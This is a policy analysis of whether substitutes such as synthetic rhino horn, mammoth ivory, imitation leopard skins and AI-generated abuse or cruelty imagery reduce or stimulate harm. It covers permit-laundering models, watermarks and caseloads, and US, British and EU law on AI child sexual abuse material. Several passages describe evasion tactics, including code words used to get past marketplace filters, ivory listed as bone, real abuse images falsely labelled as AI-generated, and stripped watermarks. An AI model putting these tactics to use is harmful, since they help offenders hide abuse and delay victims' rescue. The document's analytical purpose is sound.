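Dang Vu and colleagues cite bear bile as a market in which legal and illegal supplies coexist. Dialogue Earth's *Fake rhino horn will not curb poaching* argues that farming may have raised demand for wild bile, because an available alternative reinforces the belief that bile works. The article gives no figures for this, and the survival of a wild market is not enough to show it, since that market would also survive if most buyers had switched to farmed bile while a minority kept buying wild bile because they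 believed it was stronger.

Mammoth ivory has better support as a substitute. It comes from the remains of an extinct species, so supplying it kills no animals. Rock and MacMillan (2021), in *Can Substitutes Reduce Future Demand for Wildlife Products*, report that Farah and Boyce modeled the two ivories and concluded that mammoth ivory lowers demand for elephant ivory and so reduces the number of elephants killed. It may also allow elephants to survive at lower numbers than they otherwise could. These results come from a comparison with a hypothetical world without mammoth ivory, so they depend on assumptions about how readily buyers swap one ivory for the other.

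Mammoth ivory has an advantage over farmed horn and bile as a substitute because it is old and scarce and can be carved and displayed like elephant ivory. It might therefore satisfy buyers who care about craftsmanship or rarity. A generated image could not offer that kind of rarity. The supply of mammoth ivory is finite, which limits how many new buyers it can reach.

### Where new buyers come from

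Existing users often feel no stigma about the original product, so the worry that a copy will remove that stigma hardly applies to them. The 30 horn users interviewed for The Conversation's *We asked people in Vietnam why they use rhino horn* were unaffected by stigma. ITC's *Demand in Viet Nam for rhinoceros horn used in traditional medicine* reports no evidence of social stigma in a survey of 1,000 users of traditional medicine, of whom 239 had used horn. Cheung (2021) also found little stigma among users of Chinese medicine in Guangdong.

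Stigma matters more among people who don't buy. Rock and MacMillan surveyed 350 students in Harbin and Beijing, most of whom had never used a wildlife product. Among those who had not started using them or did not plan to continue, 70 per cent said shame helped keep them from buying, 65 per cent cited the risk of penalties and 60 per cent cited high prices. A cheap, legal copy removes all three obstacles to owning the copy, but it leads to harm only if it also weakens one of them for the real product. Shame is the most likely to weaken, because the law and the real product's price can stay the same.

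The students' answers also show why a seller's customer numbers can mislead. Among current users, 87.5 per cent were willing to use substitutes, compared with 39.6 per cent of students who had never used wildlife products and didn't intend to. But there were only 32 current users and 230 of these non-users, so about 91 of the roughly 170 students willing to use a substitute had no interest in real wildlife products. Many of them were thinking of ordinary goods such as artificial leather, so few were likely to move on to tiger bone.

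Legal status can attract buyers too, if they read it as approval. In the Hanoi experiment, people paid as much extra for legality as for wild origin. Only 6.7 per cent of them knew that storing more than 50 grams of horn was a crime, so fear of that law can't explain much of the premium. They may have taken "legal" to mean that the horn was genuine or that buying it was respectable, and either belief could persuade someone to buy horn for the first time.

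TRAFFIC calls such people "intenders". In Scoop's *New Insights Into the Consumers Behind Rhino Poaching*, TRAFFIC researcher Naomi Doak says they want horn because the people they hope to impress value it. Dang Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that at least a million Vietnamese find horn use acceptable and could afford it. Dialogue Earth, like the rhino charities, fears that imitations would draw in this group. The closest data come from the Shembe Church, where followers with a free imitation were much more likely to acquire a real skin once they found better work. But followers with steady jobs were already far more likely to own real skins before the programme began, so the imitation may have played no part.

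Wearing a durable good in public also advertises it. Leopard skin spread from Zulu royalty to ordinary churchgoers long before anyone handed out imitations, presumably partly because churchgoers saw other men wearing it. Convincing imitations keep leopard skin on show at every gathering, which could make real skins more desirable, or make leopard skin so common that owning a real one impresses nobody. The Shembe surveys cannot distinguish these effects because they covered only people who had received an imitation cape. In Zambia, no interviewee thought the imitations had created demand outside the Lozi community, but the interviewees were all insiders or officials and might not have noticed such demand.

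Marketing determines which of these people hear about a copy. Panthera gives its imitation furs away with a message about protecting leopards, and has good reason to discourage interest in real ones. A business that needs sales has to look for customers beyond the existing users. The Zambian programme is planning commercial sales to cover its costs. This would remove one of its main safeguards unless the royal household continued to control who received the furs.

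Videos of wild animals living as pets, including AI-generated ones, raise the same problem and are very unlikely to replace real purchases. Someone who wants to keep an otter or a young monkey wants to touch it and live with it, which a video can't provide. Most viewers have never thought of owning one, but the videos could make ownership look easy and normal, especially since a generated animal never bites, smells or falls ill. If that persuaded even a tiny share of a very large audience to buy one, it could add to the trade in live animals. View counts can't be used to tell whether this happens. Researchers could test it by showing some viewers the videos and others the same animals in the wild, then comparing how many in each group looked for one to buy.

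### What separates switching from stimulation

The Lozi programme came closest to pure switching because most of the people offered a copy already owned the original. In the Shembe Church, about four in five of those offered a copy had no real leopard skin. Belonging to a group that wore leopard skin made them more likely than a random stranger to buy a skin, but for most of them the imitation could only prevent or encourage a first purchase. A supplier that wants to displace harm therefore needs to know what its users were doing before. Sharing a community or an interest with existing buyers is weak evidence that they were buying too.

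A copy also has to satisfy whoever judges the original. For the paddlers, that was the king, who could change the standard for everyone with one announcement. Horn users have to please friends and business partners, none of whom can declare that laboratory horn carries the same prestige. Where no one has that authority, acceptance will probably spread slowly and not reach the buyers who care most about the real thing.

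A substitute is more likely to increase demand for the original when users still rank the original above the copy and can get it once they have the money. Lozi leaders and paddlers said that real furs had become hard to find, which made the free imitations more attractive. Shembe followers could still buy real skins openly at gatherings, and many of those who found better jobs did so. Restricting the original may therefore matter as much as improving the copy, because otherwise new users who come to want the original can easily get it.

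## How the real thing is passed off as the substitute

A government can restrict the original only if its inspectors can tell it from the legal version. Sellers can exploit any doubt to pass the original off as legal. Ivory traders in China did this with the government's own paperwork. The legal product there was stockpiled ivory, not a copy, but inspectors had the same problem telling legal from illegal.

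### China's ivory identity cards

China set up a registration system in 2004 to meet the conditions for buying ivory through CITES. The government licensed carving factories and shops and required an identity card for each piece on sale. Cards for pieces over 50 grams carried a photograph, and smaller pieces had a simpler card without one. Dealers were supposed to keep each card with its carving.

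In autumn 2011, investigators for the International Fund for Animal Welfare, a campaign group, posed as buyers of company gifts in five Chinese cities. *Making a Killing*, by Gabriel, Hua and Wang, reports that they visited 57 licensed ivory businesses and also found 101 unlicensed ones. Of the licensed businesses, two carving factories and 32 shops broke the rules. In 14 of those shops, staff talked customers out of taking the card that certified a carving as legal, saying that the piece would cost more with it or that a card could take a year to arrive. A shop that kept a card could reuse it to make similar carvings look legal. Some staff admitted selling cards to unlicensed shops as cover.

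According to the survey's summary, 20 of 32 licensed shops lacked matching cards, but the 32 included only shops that broke the rules. The team visited 55 licensed shops in all, so the true share was 36 per cent.

The photograph was supposed to tie each card to one carving. In *Ivory Worship*, Christy explains that the pictures were tiny and that carvers repeated the same religious and traditional designs, so one card could fit many pieces. Christy thought the system was worse than having none. The cards became "tradable in a secondary market", which Hsiang and Sekar cite as evidence that the legal trade helped smugglers.

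Retail prices give a rough idea of what a card could be worth. In 2017, TRAFFIC found that a pair of ivory chopsticks cost $542 on average in the legal market and $153 in the illegal one. A dealer who made smuggled chopsticks look legal could therefore gain up to $389 a pair, although better carving may explain part of the legal pairs' higher price.

Licensed factories also had a reason to use smuggled ivory, because the government released only about 5 tonnes a year to 36 of them. One owner told the investigators that the ration lasted two months and that the factory had to carve smuggled ivory to stay open all year. A manufacturer of synthetic goods can make as much as it can sell, so it would not have this motive.

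Many traders didn't use cards. According to *Mainland China*, by the campaign group the Environmental Investigation Agency, most of the ivory traded in China since 2008 was sold outside the permit scheme. Sellers in Beijing told Gabriel and colleagues' investigators that inspectors came about every six months and that the markets usually got a warning first. Traders who were unlikely to get caught had little reason to pay for cards as cover.

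### When a poacher buys a permit

Chen and 't Sas-Rolfes build their model on that comparison. In it, a government lets companies sell synthetic horn if they buy a permit for each unit. Inspectors can't tell synthetic horn from real horn, so poachers can buy the same permits at the same price. The researchers chose this as the worst case, since a real government would try to keep poachers out.

A poacher with one unit of horn expects to earn:

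- without a permit: (1 − μ) × p − μ × φ
- with a permit: p − γ

Here p is the price of horn, μ is the chance of capture, φ is the penalty and γ is the cost of the permit. A poacher who gets caught loses the horn and pays the penalty.

The permit pays if p − γ is greater than (1 − μ) × p − μ × φ. Moving the terms around gives μ × (p + φ) > γ. The left side is what the poacher expects to lose through capture, so the permit is worth buying if it costs less than that. Solving for the price gives the threshold above which poachers launder:

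p > γ/μ − φ

If a permit costs $8,000, the chance of capture is 0.2 and the penalty is $25,000, the threshold is $8,000/0.2 − $25,000 = $15,000. A more expensive permit raises the threshold, so fewer poachers launder. Better policing of unpermitted sales and heavier penalties lower it, because they increase the expected loss from selling without a permit.

Legal copies reduce poaching through the price effect, because the extra supply lowers the price of all horn. They also increase it through the laundering effect, because permits protect poachers from arrest and confiscation. If the new price is below the threshold, nobody launders and poaching falls. Above the threshold, the result depends on which effect is larger.

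Substitutes work better when demand is inelastic. If buyers barely respond to price, the price has to fall a long way before they will take the extra horn, so poachers earn much less and have less income to protect with a permit. When demand is elastic, a small price cut attracts enough buyers to absorb both the copies and the laundered horn.

### The rhino horn example

Chen and 't Sas-Rolfes illustrate the model with the Chinese market. Horn sells for $26,000 per kilogram, and 2,572 kg reaches buyers. The chance of capture is 0.2, and the penalty is $25,000, the income a prisoner loses over ten years at $2,500 a year. Synthetic horn costs $500 per kilogram to make, and its makers can supply at most 1,000 kg. The elasticity of demand is −0.5.

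Before the copies go on sale, inspectors seize a fifth of the horn, so poachers must take 3,215 kg for 2,572 kg to reach buyers. (A footnote in the paper gives 3,340 kg, which doesn't match a chance of capture of exactly 0.2.) The table shows what happens once the copies are on sale.

| Permit cost | Threshold price | Market price | Horn poached (kg) | Do poachers launder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
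| $6,000 | $5,000 | $18,018 | 2,089 | Yes |
| $8,000 | $15,000 | $19,593 | 1,962 | Yes |
| $9,000 | $20,000 | $20,395 | 1,904 | Yes |
| $10,000 | $25,000 | $21,944 | 2,249 | No |

Poaching is 30 to 41 per cent lower than without the copies, even when poachers can launder freely.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity. With a $1,000 permit, the same equations give a 23 per cent fall in poaching. If the elasticity is instead −1.5, as the choice experiment with horn users in Hanoi suggested, poaching rises by about 10 per cent at that permit price. Raising the price to $9,000 would turn that rise into a fall of about 27 per cent. Whether a substitute increases or reduces poaching can therefore depend on how much laundering costs.

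Chen and 't Sas-Rolfes also conclude that raising the permit cost for poachers alone always helps. Their proof starts with the case where poachers keep laundering horn after their permits become more expensive. The market price can't fall, so buyers purchase no more horn in total. Synthetic horn makers sell at least as much as before, so the amount of poached horn can't rise.

The proof does not cover what happens when poachers stop laundering, and in that case the paper's own figures contradict its conclusion. When the permit cost rises from $9,000 to $10,000, laundering ends and poaching rises by 18 per cent. In the table, the cost rises for everyone, but the makers of synthetic horn sell their full 1,000 kg at either cost, so raising it only for poachers would give the same result. Near the point where laundering ends, a permit costs a poacher about as much as the risk it removes. But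 once poachers sell without permits, inspectors seize a fifth of their horn. Horn becomes scarcer and its price rises, so poachers kill more rhinos.

By the threshold formula, laundering stops completely when a permit costs about $9,400. Poaching at that cost is still well below its level without the copies, so this is a reason to doubt the word "always" but not to allow laundering.

The researchers call these numbers purely illustrative. They left out traders who stockpile horn and the layers of middlemen between poacher and buyer. They also had to guess the production cost from the synthetic diamond industry, because good synthetic horn did not yet exist. The 1,000 kg limit matters most for the comparison with AI. The researchers imposed it because unlimited cheap copies would have pushed the price so low that no poacher would supply any horn.

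### Disguises that cost less than a permit

Sellers of real ivory can often do without a permit by saying it is something else. In *Disguising Elephant Ivory as Other Materials in the Online Trade*, Venturini and Roberts examined 3,214 listings on eBay's British site for netsuke, small Japanese carvings once used to fasten a container to a kimono cord. Ten years earlier, eBay had pledged to ban ivory. They looked in the photographs for the cross-hatched lines found in elephant ivory and identified 72 likely ivory pieces. Sellers had listed 42 of these as some kind of bone. A month later, 38 of the 72 had sold, and only one had disappeared from the site before its sale ended.

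Some of those sellers may not have known what they had, but others elsewhere clearly did. Dealers in Manila advised Christy to tell US customs officers that an ivory statue was made of resin. After large Chinese shopping sites began filtering out the word for ivory, Gabriel and colleagues found sellers using code words to get past the filters and detailed photographs to show buyers the material was genuine.

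A copy can also take the original's place during an inspection. In Neme's *Why Shutting Down China’s Ivory Trade Won’t Be Easy* (2016), a trader describes putting fake horns on imported rhino trophies so that the real horns can be sold and inspectors still see a complete trophy. In the Philippines, according to Christy, thieves replaced seized tusks in a government storeroom with plastic duplicates. This trick has no close equivalent for files, because someone who copies a file still has the original.

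### What a permit would be for a file

Nobody issues permits for generated videos. The closest equivalent is whatever persuades a platform, an investigator or a court that a file is synthetic, such as a caption, a watermark or the owner's word. Suppose a website bans recordings of real animal cruelty but allows generated videos of it. Writing "made with AI" under a real recording costs nothing. With γ at zero, the threshold price is −φ, so the false label is worthwhile whatever the recording sells for. Even someone who shares the recording for free benefits, because the label lowers the risk of punishment.

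The permit in the model removes all risk of capture, while a false caption gives less protection. If the caption halves that risk, it is worth half as much as the permit, but it still costs nothing.

The caption can lose the seller money, though, if buyers want the real thing. In the rhino example, at a price of $20,000, escaping capture is worth 0.2 × $45,000 = $9,000 to a poacher. If the synthetic label cut the price of the horn by $6,000, the poacher would pay at most $3,000 for the permit. A seller of real cruelty videos would likewise lose customers by calling them generated, but can avoid most of that loss by telling customers the truth in private, as the ivory sellers did with their photographs.

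Recordings that people swap or give away again have no price effect, so only the laundering effect remains. But the odd result at the end of the rhino table probably doesn't apply to files. When police seize one copy of a recording, they don't make it scarce, so seizures wouldn't encourage more abuse by raising its price.

Falsely labeling real CSAM as AI-generated usually can't make it legal, because many countries ban the synthetic version too, but it could delay a child's rescue. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt (2024), in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, warn that offenders may put AI labels on photographs of real abuse. Platforms or police might then treat the case as less urgent and take longer to identify the child. They present this as a risk and have not measured it, but false labels could do a great deal of harm even if they rarely worked.

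After the Supreme Court's 2002 decision in *Ashcroft*, people worried that defendants would escape conviction by claiming that real images were computer-generated. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt report that this defence routinely failed, because computer-generated images weren't realistic enough and prosecutors could prove that the photographs were real. The first reason has weakened. Pfefferkorn writes in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that people routinely mistake explicit images from open-source models for real ones.

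Once prosecutors have witnesses, expert testimony or file records showing that an image is real, a defendant needs evidence, not just speculation, that it was AI-generated. In the few early cases that Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt found, prosecutors avoided the question by choosing charges, such as obscenity, that apply even if the image is AI-generated. A false claim that an image is AI-generated is therefore probably more useful to an offender when a moderator has to make a quick decision than at a trial, where experts can examine the file.

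### Marks that show a file is synthetic or real

Provenance marks could make it harder to launder a real recording as synthetic, but only if they are hard to forge, because the offender wants to add the mark to a real file. A mark that is hard to remove helps stop people passing synthetic files off as real, but even a watermark that survived every kind of editing would be useless against laundering if anyone could add it to a real file.

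According to *Lab-grown horns and tusks could stop poaching—or not* (2018), scientists suggested building DNA barcodes or microscopic features into synthetic horn. If the law required a barcode in every copy, inspectors could treat any horn without one as poached. A poacher would then have to counterfeit the barcode, while an honest manufacturer would pay little extra. China's ivory cards were much easier to misuse because they weren't attached to the carvings. A caption on a video has the same weakness, but a watermark that only the developer can write is closer to the barcode.

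The barcode rule works only if all legal copies carry the mark, and image generators are far from meeting that condition. Stable Diffusion adds an invisible watermark by default, but Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt say that removing it is easy and common among people who make AI CSAM. An unmarked file may therefore be synthetic or real. Treating every unmarked file as real would remove the benefit of falsely captioning a real one as synthetic, but it would also send investigators looking for victims who do not exist. The European Union's marking rule reduces this problem for developers that comply, but it can't stop an offender from adding a forged mark to a real recording.

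Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt recommend combining a visible label with a hidden record, both of which should resist tampering or at least reveal it. They also want viewers to have a simple way to check that a file labelled as AI-generated really is. They list tamper-resistant marks as an open area of research, along with the question of which provenance technologies courts will accept. Checking matters as much as labelling because a label can be forged. A developer that kept a secure record of its outputs could tell an investigator whether a file matched one of them, which would expose a forged mark bearing its name. The record would not help with files labelled as coming from another developer's model.

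A file can also be marked as real, for example by a camera that adds a digital signature when it records. This would help a journalist or witness who wants people to believe the footage. It would do little to prevent laundering, because an offender who wants a real recording to look synthetic can leave the signature off. It could even help someone sell recordings of real cruelty, by proving to sceptical buyers that the recordings are genuine, as a rhino's tail does for buyers of horn.

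Investigators need ways to recognise real material without the offender's cooperation. For rhino horn, Chen and 't Sas-Rolfes point to a genetic database that can match a seized horn to tissue from a particular poached animal. For abuse images, child-safety organisations keep databases of digital fingerprints of known material. If a file labelled as AI matches a known photograph of real abuse, the label is false. But fingerprint matching works only for material that someone has already found and identified, so it does not help with a new recording, where a child may still be in danger.

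An accurate label can still mislead if it doesn't distinguish generated files from altered ones. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt describe a North Carolina case in which a man used an AI application to turn ordinary photographs of real children into sexual images. Those images had real victims, even though the label "made with AI" would have been accurate. The form that US companies use to report suspected abuse material has a box marked "Generative AI", but its meaning varies from one company to another, as Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*.

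A more useful mark would record whether the user supplied a photograph or video of a real person. The developer's system has that information when it creates the file, but someone who finds the file later may have no way to find out.

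## What happens to enforcement when copies and originals look alike

The person who finds an unlabelled file is often an investigator with a backlog. A synthetic file takes up the investigator's time even if nobody meant to deceive, because it looks like evidence of a crime against a real victim until someone examines it.

### A queue of 2,000 files

Suppose a police unit can examine 1,000 files a month and receives 800, all showing real victims. It examines every one. Then 1,200 synthetic files a month start to arrive as well, and nobody can tell them apart at a glance. The unit now has time for only half of its 2,000 files. If it picks them at random, the number of real files it reaches is:

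capacity × real files / all files = 1,000 × 800 / 2,000 = 400

The unit misses 400 real files that it would previously have examined, although offenders have not produced any more of them.

A sorting tool can recover most of that loss. Suppose it removes 90 per cent of the synthetic files but wrongly removes 5 per cent of the real ones. That leaves 120 synthetic and 760 real files, and the unit has time to examine them all. The other 40 real files are among the 1,120 that the tool removed and nobody examines. If the unit used its spare time to examine 120 of those at random, it would find about four of the real files.

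| Synthetic files a month | Sorting tool | Files left to examine | Real files examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 800 | 800 |
| 1,200 | No | 2,000 | 400 |
| 1,200 | Yes | 880 | 760 |
| 2,400 | Yes | 1,000 | 760 |
| 12,000 | Yes | 1,960 | 388 |
| 12,000 | No | 12,800 | 63 |

With the tool, the unit can handle up to 2,400 synthetic files. Beyond that, it reaches fewer real files, and at 12,000 synthetic files it reaches fewer than it did without the tool at 1,200. A more cautious tool would not help much. If it removed only 80 per cent of 1,200 synthetic files and set aside 1 per cent of the real ones, it would leave 1,032 files, and the unit would reach 767 real ones, seven more than with the first tool.

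The 40 misclassified files are probably the real ones that look most like generated files, so the tool could miss the same victim month after month. Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn that AI alterations to abuse images may hide details that investigators need to identify a child.

The example also assumes that synthetic files have no victims, which is often untrue. In *Generative AI (GAI)*, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, counts more than 275 direct victims of AI CSAM identified in 2024 and 2025. So even with a perfect AI detector, police would not know which files they could safely ignore.

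### How much synthetic material investigators receive

The known share of synthetic files in real caseloads is far smaller than in the example. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery in 2025. Only 491 reports contained realistic AI imagery, up from 193 in 2024, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. One report can cover many files, and analysts found 8,029 illegal images and videos through these 491.

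Of the 8,029 files, 4,586 were still images. These made up about 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images analysts recorded that year, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The other 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 in 2024. The combined total rose by only 14 per cent, according to the IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026), so the number of still images must have fallen from about 7,000.

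The number of still images then rose again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF analysts found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than in all of 2025. That comparison makes the trend look steeper than it is, because the 2025 total was low. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be about 1.8 times that of 2024.

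These counts depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. They also depend on analysts recognising synthetic images, which has become harder. In 2025, IWF analysts found that the visual signs they used to mention for spotting synthetic images no longer worked, so some of the 99 per cent they counted as real may be synthetic.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million files. It links 1.5 million of those reports to generative AI, but more than 1.1 million of these came from Amazon AI Services, which had detected suspected abuse material in training data and gave no information that could lead police to an offender or a victim. NCMEC now gives a total of more than 400,000, which excludes the Amazon reports. There were 67,000 AI-linked reports in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023, so the increase from 2024 to 2025 was 22-fold with the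 Amazon reports and 6-fold without them.

About half of the 400,000 reports do not say how anyone used AI:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possessing, making or trying to make AI CSAM | More than 182,000 |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Other AI-related exploitation of children | More than 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to know what it was | More than 200,000 |

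An investigator can't treat a report in the last row as low priority, because it might concern a real child in danger rather than a wholly synthetic image. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) points out that the reports are tips, so they don't show how many images or victims there were.

Companies leave NCMEC to identify most AI-generated material. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted reports flagged just over 11,000. Pfefferkorn explains that companies have little reason to do more. US law requires them to report apparent abuse material involving real children, and they risk prosecution and heavy fines if they don't. But they face almost no legal risk for reporting an image that turns out to be lawful, so they gain nothing by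 paying experts to work out whether an image is synthetic.

AI-linked reports were about 2 per cent of the 21.3 million, and even if all 158,000 labelled files had arrived in 2025, they would have been about 1 per cent of the files that NCMEC staff labelled that year. On these numbers, investigators are far from the loss of coverage in the example. But synthetic files probably take up a larger share of staff time than of files. Only 48 per cent of the images and 28 per cent of the videos in the 2025 reports were unique, and NCMEC uses software to recognise repeats so that its staff can concentrate on new files. A newly generated file has no earlier match, so the software can't recognise it the first time it arrives.

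### CITES and the lookalike specimen

Governments can spare inspectors some of this work by applying the same rules to copies and originals, so that nobody has to prove which is which. A study that CITES members discussed at their 2019 conference proposed regulating laboratory-made wildlife products as wild where people can't distinguish them from wild ones, and suggested that some regulation might be necessary even where they can.

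CITES covers any "readily recognizable" part or derivative of a listed species. A specimen meets this test if its papers, packaging, label or any other circumstances make it appear to come from such a species. In *Specimens Produced Through Biotechnology* (2022), the treaty's Standing Committee proposed that governments should consider any product of biotechnology that meets the test to be readily recognizable, unless CITES specifically exempts it. The CITES conference that November amended the relevant resolution and called for guidance on how to apply the amendment.

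The rule is only a recommendation to governments, and the committee thought it too early to define new terms such as "biotechnology". Governments did not seem to regard wholly synthetic musk as a CITES specimen. The horsehair horn from Oxford and Fudan might not count as biotechnology, but it would probably fall under the general test if a trader labelled it as rhino horn.

The members also left several practical questions to the Standing Committee in 2022. One of them, reproduced in CITES's *Specimens Produced Through Biotechnology* (2025), was how to stop poached goods from entering the market with a valid permit for a synthetic product. The adopted list of questions omits two from the draft, about the expected caseload and about whether regulation was necessary yet when the existing trade was mainly in cell lines, plants and a few extracts.

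By early 2025 the working group appeared to have been mostly inactive, and the United States was the only country to answer a request for comments on its work. The treaty's secretariat proposed renewing the instructions for another three years. On 5 December 2025, three years after governments had agreed to treat many copies as originals, the next conference told its scientific committees to continue advising on the subject, according to CITES's *Specimens produced through biotechnology* (2025).

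The rule probably saves customs officers from having to prove that a horn came from a wild rhino before they ask for its papers. It also burdens honest manufacturers with extra paperwork and loses them trade. People don't use rhino horn to tell stories or express opinions, so CITES could adopt the rule without the free-speech objection that defeated a similar law on images.

### The arguments the Supreme Court rejected in 2002

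Congress's 1996 law treated images that appeared to show a minor as if they did. Pfefferkorn describes two relevant exceptions to free speech that the Supreme Court already recognised when it considered the law in *Ashcroft*. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), the government can ban obscenity, meaning sexual material that appeals to prurient interest, is patently offensive and lacks serious value. Under *New York v. Ferber* (1982), it can ban sexual images of real children even when they are not obscene, because producing and circulating them harms those children. A virtual image that was not obscene fell outside both exceptions, so the government needed another reason to ban it.

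The government repeated Congress's fear that virtual images would whet viewers' appetites and argued that abusers could also use them to groom children. The Court held that neither risk justified a ban and that the government can't prohibit speech just because it is unsuitable for children.

The government argued that it could not eliminate the trade in real images while virtual ones remained on sale. The Court rejected this argument for a legal reason as well as Justice Kennedy's economic one. Making a virtual image involves no abuse, so the Court saw no underlying crime for the ban to deter.

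Congress wanted to stop guilty people from escaping conviction because prosecutors could not prove that a picture showed a real child. The Court answered that banning protected speech in order to reach unprotected speech "turns the First Amendment upside down". It reasoned that even if lookalikes made prosecution harder, the government had to bear that difficulty, at least when the alternative was to ban a substantial amount of lawful expression.

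Kennedy wrote that the ban might reach works such as film versions of *Romeo and Juliet*, because an adult actor can appear to be a minor. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but wrote that the government should be able to try a narrower law if technology ever made it impossible to prove that real images were real.

### The 2003 statute and current US law

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from" and limited the clause to digital and computer images that an ordinary viewer would take for a real minor. It excluded drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Pfefferkorn doubts that the new wording differs much from the old, and a group of senators warned at the time that it might be unconstitutional. By early 2024 no court had ruled on whether it was. Older virtual images were probably too unrealistic for the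 clause to apply, so prosecutors had few chances to test it.

The Act also created a separate offence for obscene images of minors. It covers any visual depiction, including drawings, and prosecutors do not have to show that the child exists. Courts have largely upheld the offence because it relies on the *Miller* test, but prosecutors have seldom used it. In December 2023 Pfefferkorn found 138 federal decisions citing it and 7,475 citing the main child pornography statute. Obscenity takes more work to prove, and convictions can be overturned. In 2022 a federal appeals court reversed a conviction over one simple drawing because it did not find the drawing patently offensive.

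Pfefferkorn's analysis of how these laws apply to AI images comes down to facts about each image:

- If it shows an identifiable child, the government can generally ban it.
- If the model's training data included real abuse images, the government can probably ban it, because making it relied on harm to those children.
- If it is obscene, the government can ban it whether or not it involves a real child.
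- If none of these applies, the First Amendment probably protects it.

Most AI CSAM would probably be obscene, so few images may be protected. The Seventh Circuit's 2026 ruling on obscene images kept at home adds a limited exception for private possession. Still, to avoid the obscenity test, prosecutors have to investigate where an image came from, and the image does not show what its model was trained on. For a Stable Diffusion image, for example, they would need to show that it came from one of the early versions trained partly on abuse images.

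US law is also more tolerant of copies presented as copies than of copies presented as real. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court said that people could lawfully trade simulated material if they offered and sought it as simulated. Pfefferkorn treats the case as confirming *Ashcroft*. Under the ruling, a seller who tried to flood the market with fakes presented as real, as Pembient hoped to do with rhino horn, could not rely on this protection.

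### British and European law

British law largely applies the same rule to copies and originals. Since 1994, the Protection of Children Act 1978 has covered "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. If a pseudo-photograph gives the impression of showing a child, the law treats it as showing a child. A separate 2009 law covers non-photographic images such as cartoons and drawings, so a less realistic image can still be illegal under a different offence.

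The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) says that when its analysts can't distinguish an AI image from a photograph, they add it to the same lists that companies use to block and remove real abuse images. This simplifies the analysts' work because they can act without first finding out whether the child exists.

Pandey reports that Britain has also made it illegal to adapt an AI model to produce AI CSAM or to distribute such a model, and that a developer who builds one for the most realistic material can go to prison for up to five years. Banning a model avoids having to decide the status of each image it produces. Pfefferkorn suggested a narrower ban for the United States, limited to models whose training data included real abuse images, because it would stand a better chance in court.

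The EU's new AI Act rules also concern systems and the companies that provide them. Criminal law on the images still varies by country, and the IWF reports that AI CSAM is not illegal in some member states. A proposed revision of the EU's child sexual abuse directive would criminalise producing and distributing it throughout the union. Legislators were still negotiating the revision in March 2026, and the IWF was still urging the EU to act when the organisation released its half-year figures that autumn (IWF, 2026).

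### What equal treatment gains and costs

Banning both real and AI-generated images helps mainly in court and in removing material. In Britain, saying that an image is AI-generated is no defence, because the image is illegal either way. This also removes most of the incentive to falsely label a real photograph as AI-generated.

Equal treatment does much less for the police unit with 2,000 files. If the unit picks files at random, it still reaches only 400 of the 800 real ones, because making the other 1,200 illegal does not help anyone find a child. Its workload might grow, since each synthetic file is now evidence of an offence. A ban lets the unit examine more of the real files only if it leads people to make or share fewer synthetic ones. For the unit to examine all 800 without a sorting tool, the number of synthetic files would have to fall by 83 per cent, from 1,200 to 200.

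The Internet Watch Foundation's (IWF) rising counts of AI-generated child sexual abuse material do not show whether bans reduce its production. The material was already illegal in Britain when the counts rose, but the IWF looks for it worldwide, including in countries with weaker laws. The counts also can't show how much more people would have produced if British law had allowed it.

The more broadly a government defines the copy, the more lawful expression it restricts. A rule limited to images that pass for photographs doesn't cover novels, drawings or most animation. The British law on drawings also covers work that nobody could mistake for evidence of abuse, so the need to save investigators' time can't justify that part of it. The proposed EU directive would cover some written material too, but only text intended to facilitate or encourage child sexual abuse, so it should exclude a novel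 that depicts abuse to condemn it.

Companies that report anything doubtful sometimes report innocent photographs, including one a parent took for a child's doctor. Pfefferkorn notes that such reports can severely disrupt people's lives. Better image generators could make these mistakes more common, because a company that can no longer trust its staff to recognise a synthetic image has another reason to report everything.

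For AI CSAM, these drawbacks are a reason to define the offence carefully, but a weak reason to let people make realistic images. The material often harms real children directly, and banning photorealistic images of this kind restricts very little lawful expression. Generated animal cruelty is a harder case. Treating every realistic video of cruelty as a recording of a crime would save investigators some work, but it would also catch feature films and campaign videos that re-create cruelty to oppose it. If the law exempted such work, investigators would again have to do some of the sorting that the rule was meant to avoid.

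A strict ban can also hinder safety testing. A developer that tests whether its model will produce AI CSAM may commit an offence if the model does. The British government has announced plans to let designated authorities run such tests, which would reduce the problem. But the IWF points out that the law does not require companies to carry out or share such tests before they release a model.

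## Whether fictional and synthetic content satisfies or stimulates its users

Many people who abuse children or torment animals do it for their own satisfaction, not for money, so a substitute can't stop them by making the harm less profitable. It could still change their behavior by affecting them directly. Defenders of substitutes usually describe the content as an outlet. Critics, including Congress in 1996, reply that it stimulates users' appetites. Both sides tend to combine claims that need different evidence.

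### Four claims about the user

Content can displace offending by occupying time the user might otherwise have spent on it, or by relieving a desire, which leaves the user less inclined to offend afterwards. It can stimulate demand by strengthening a desire, or by making an act seem normal, even to people who never wanted to commit it.

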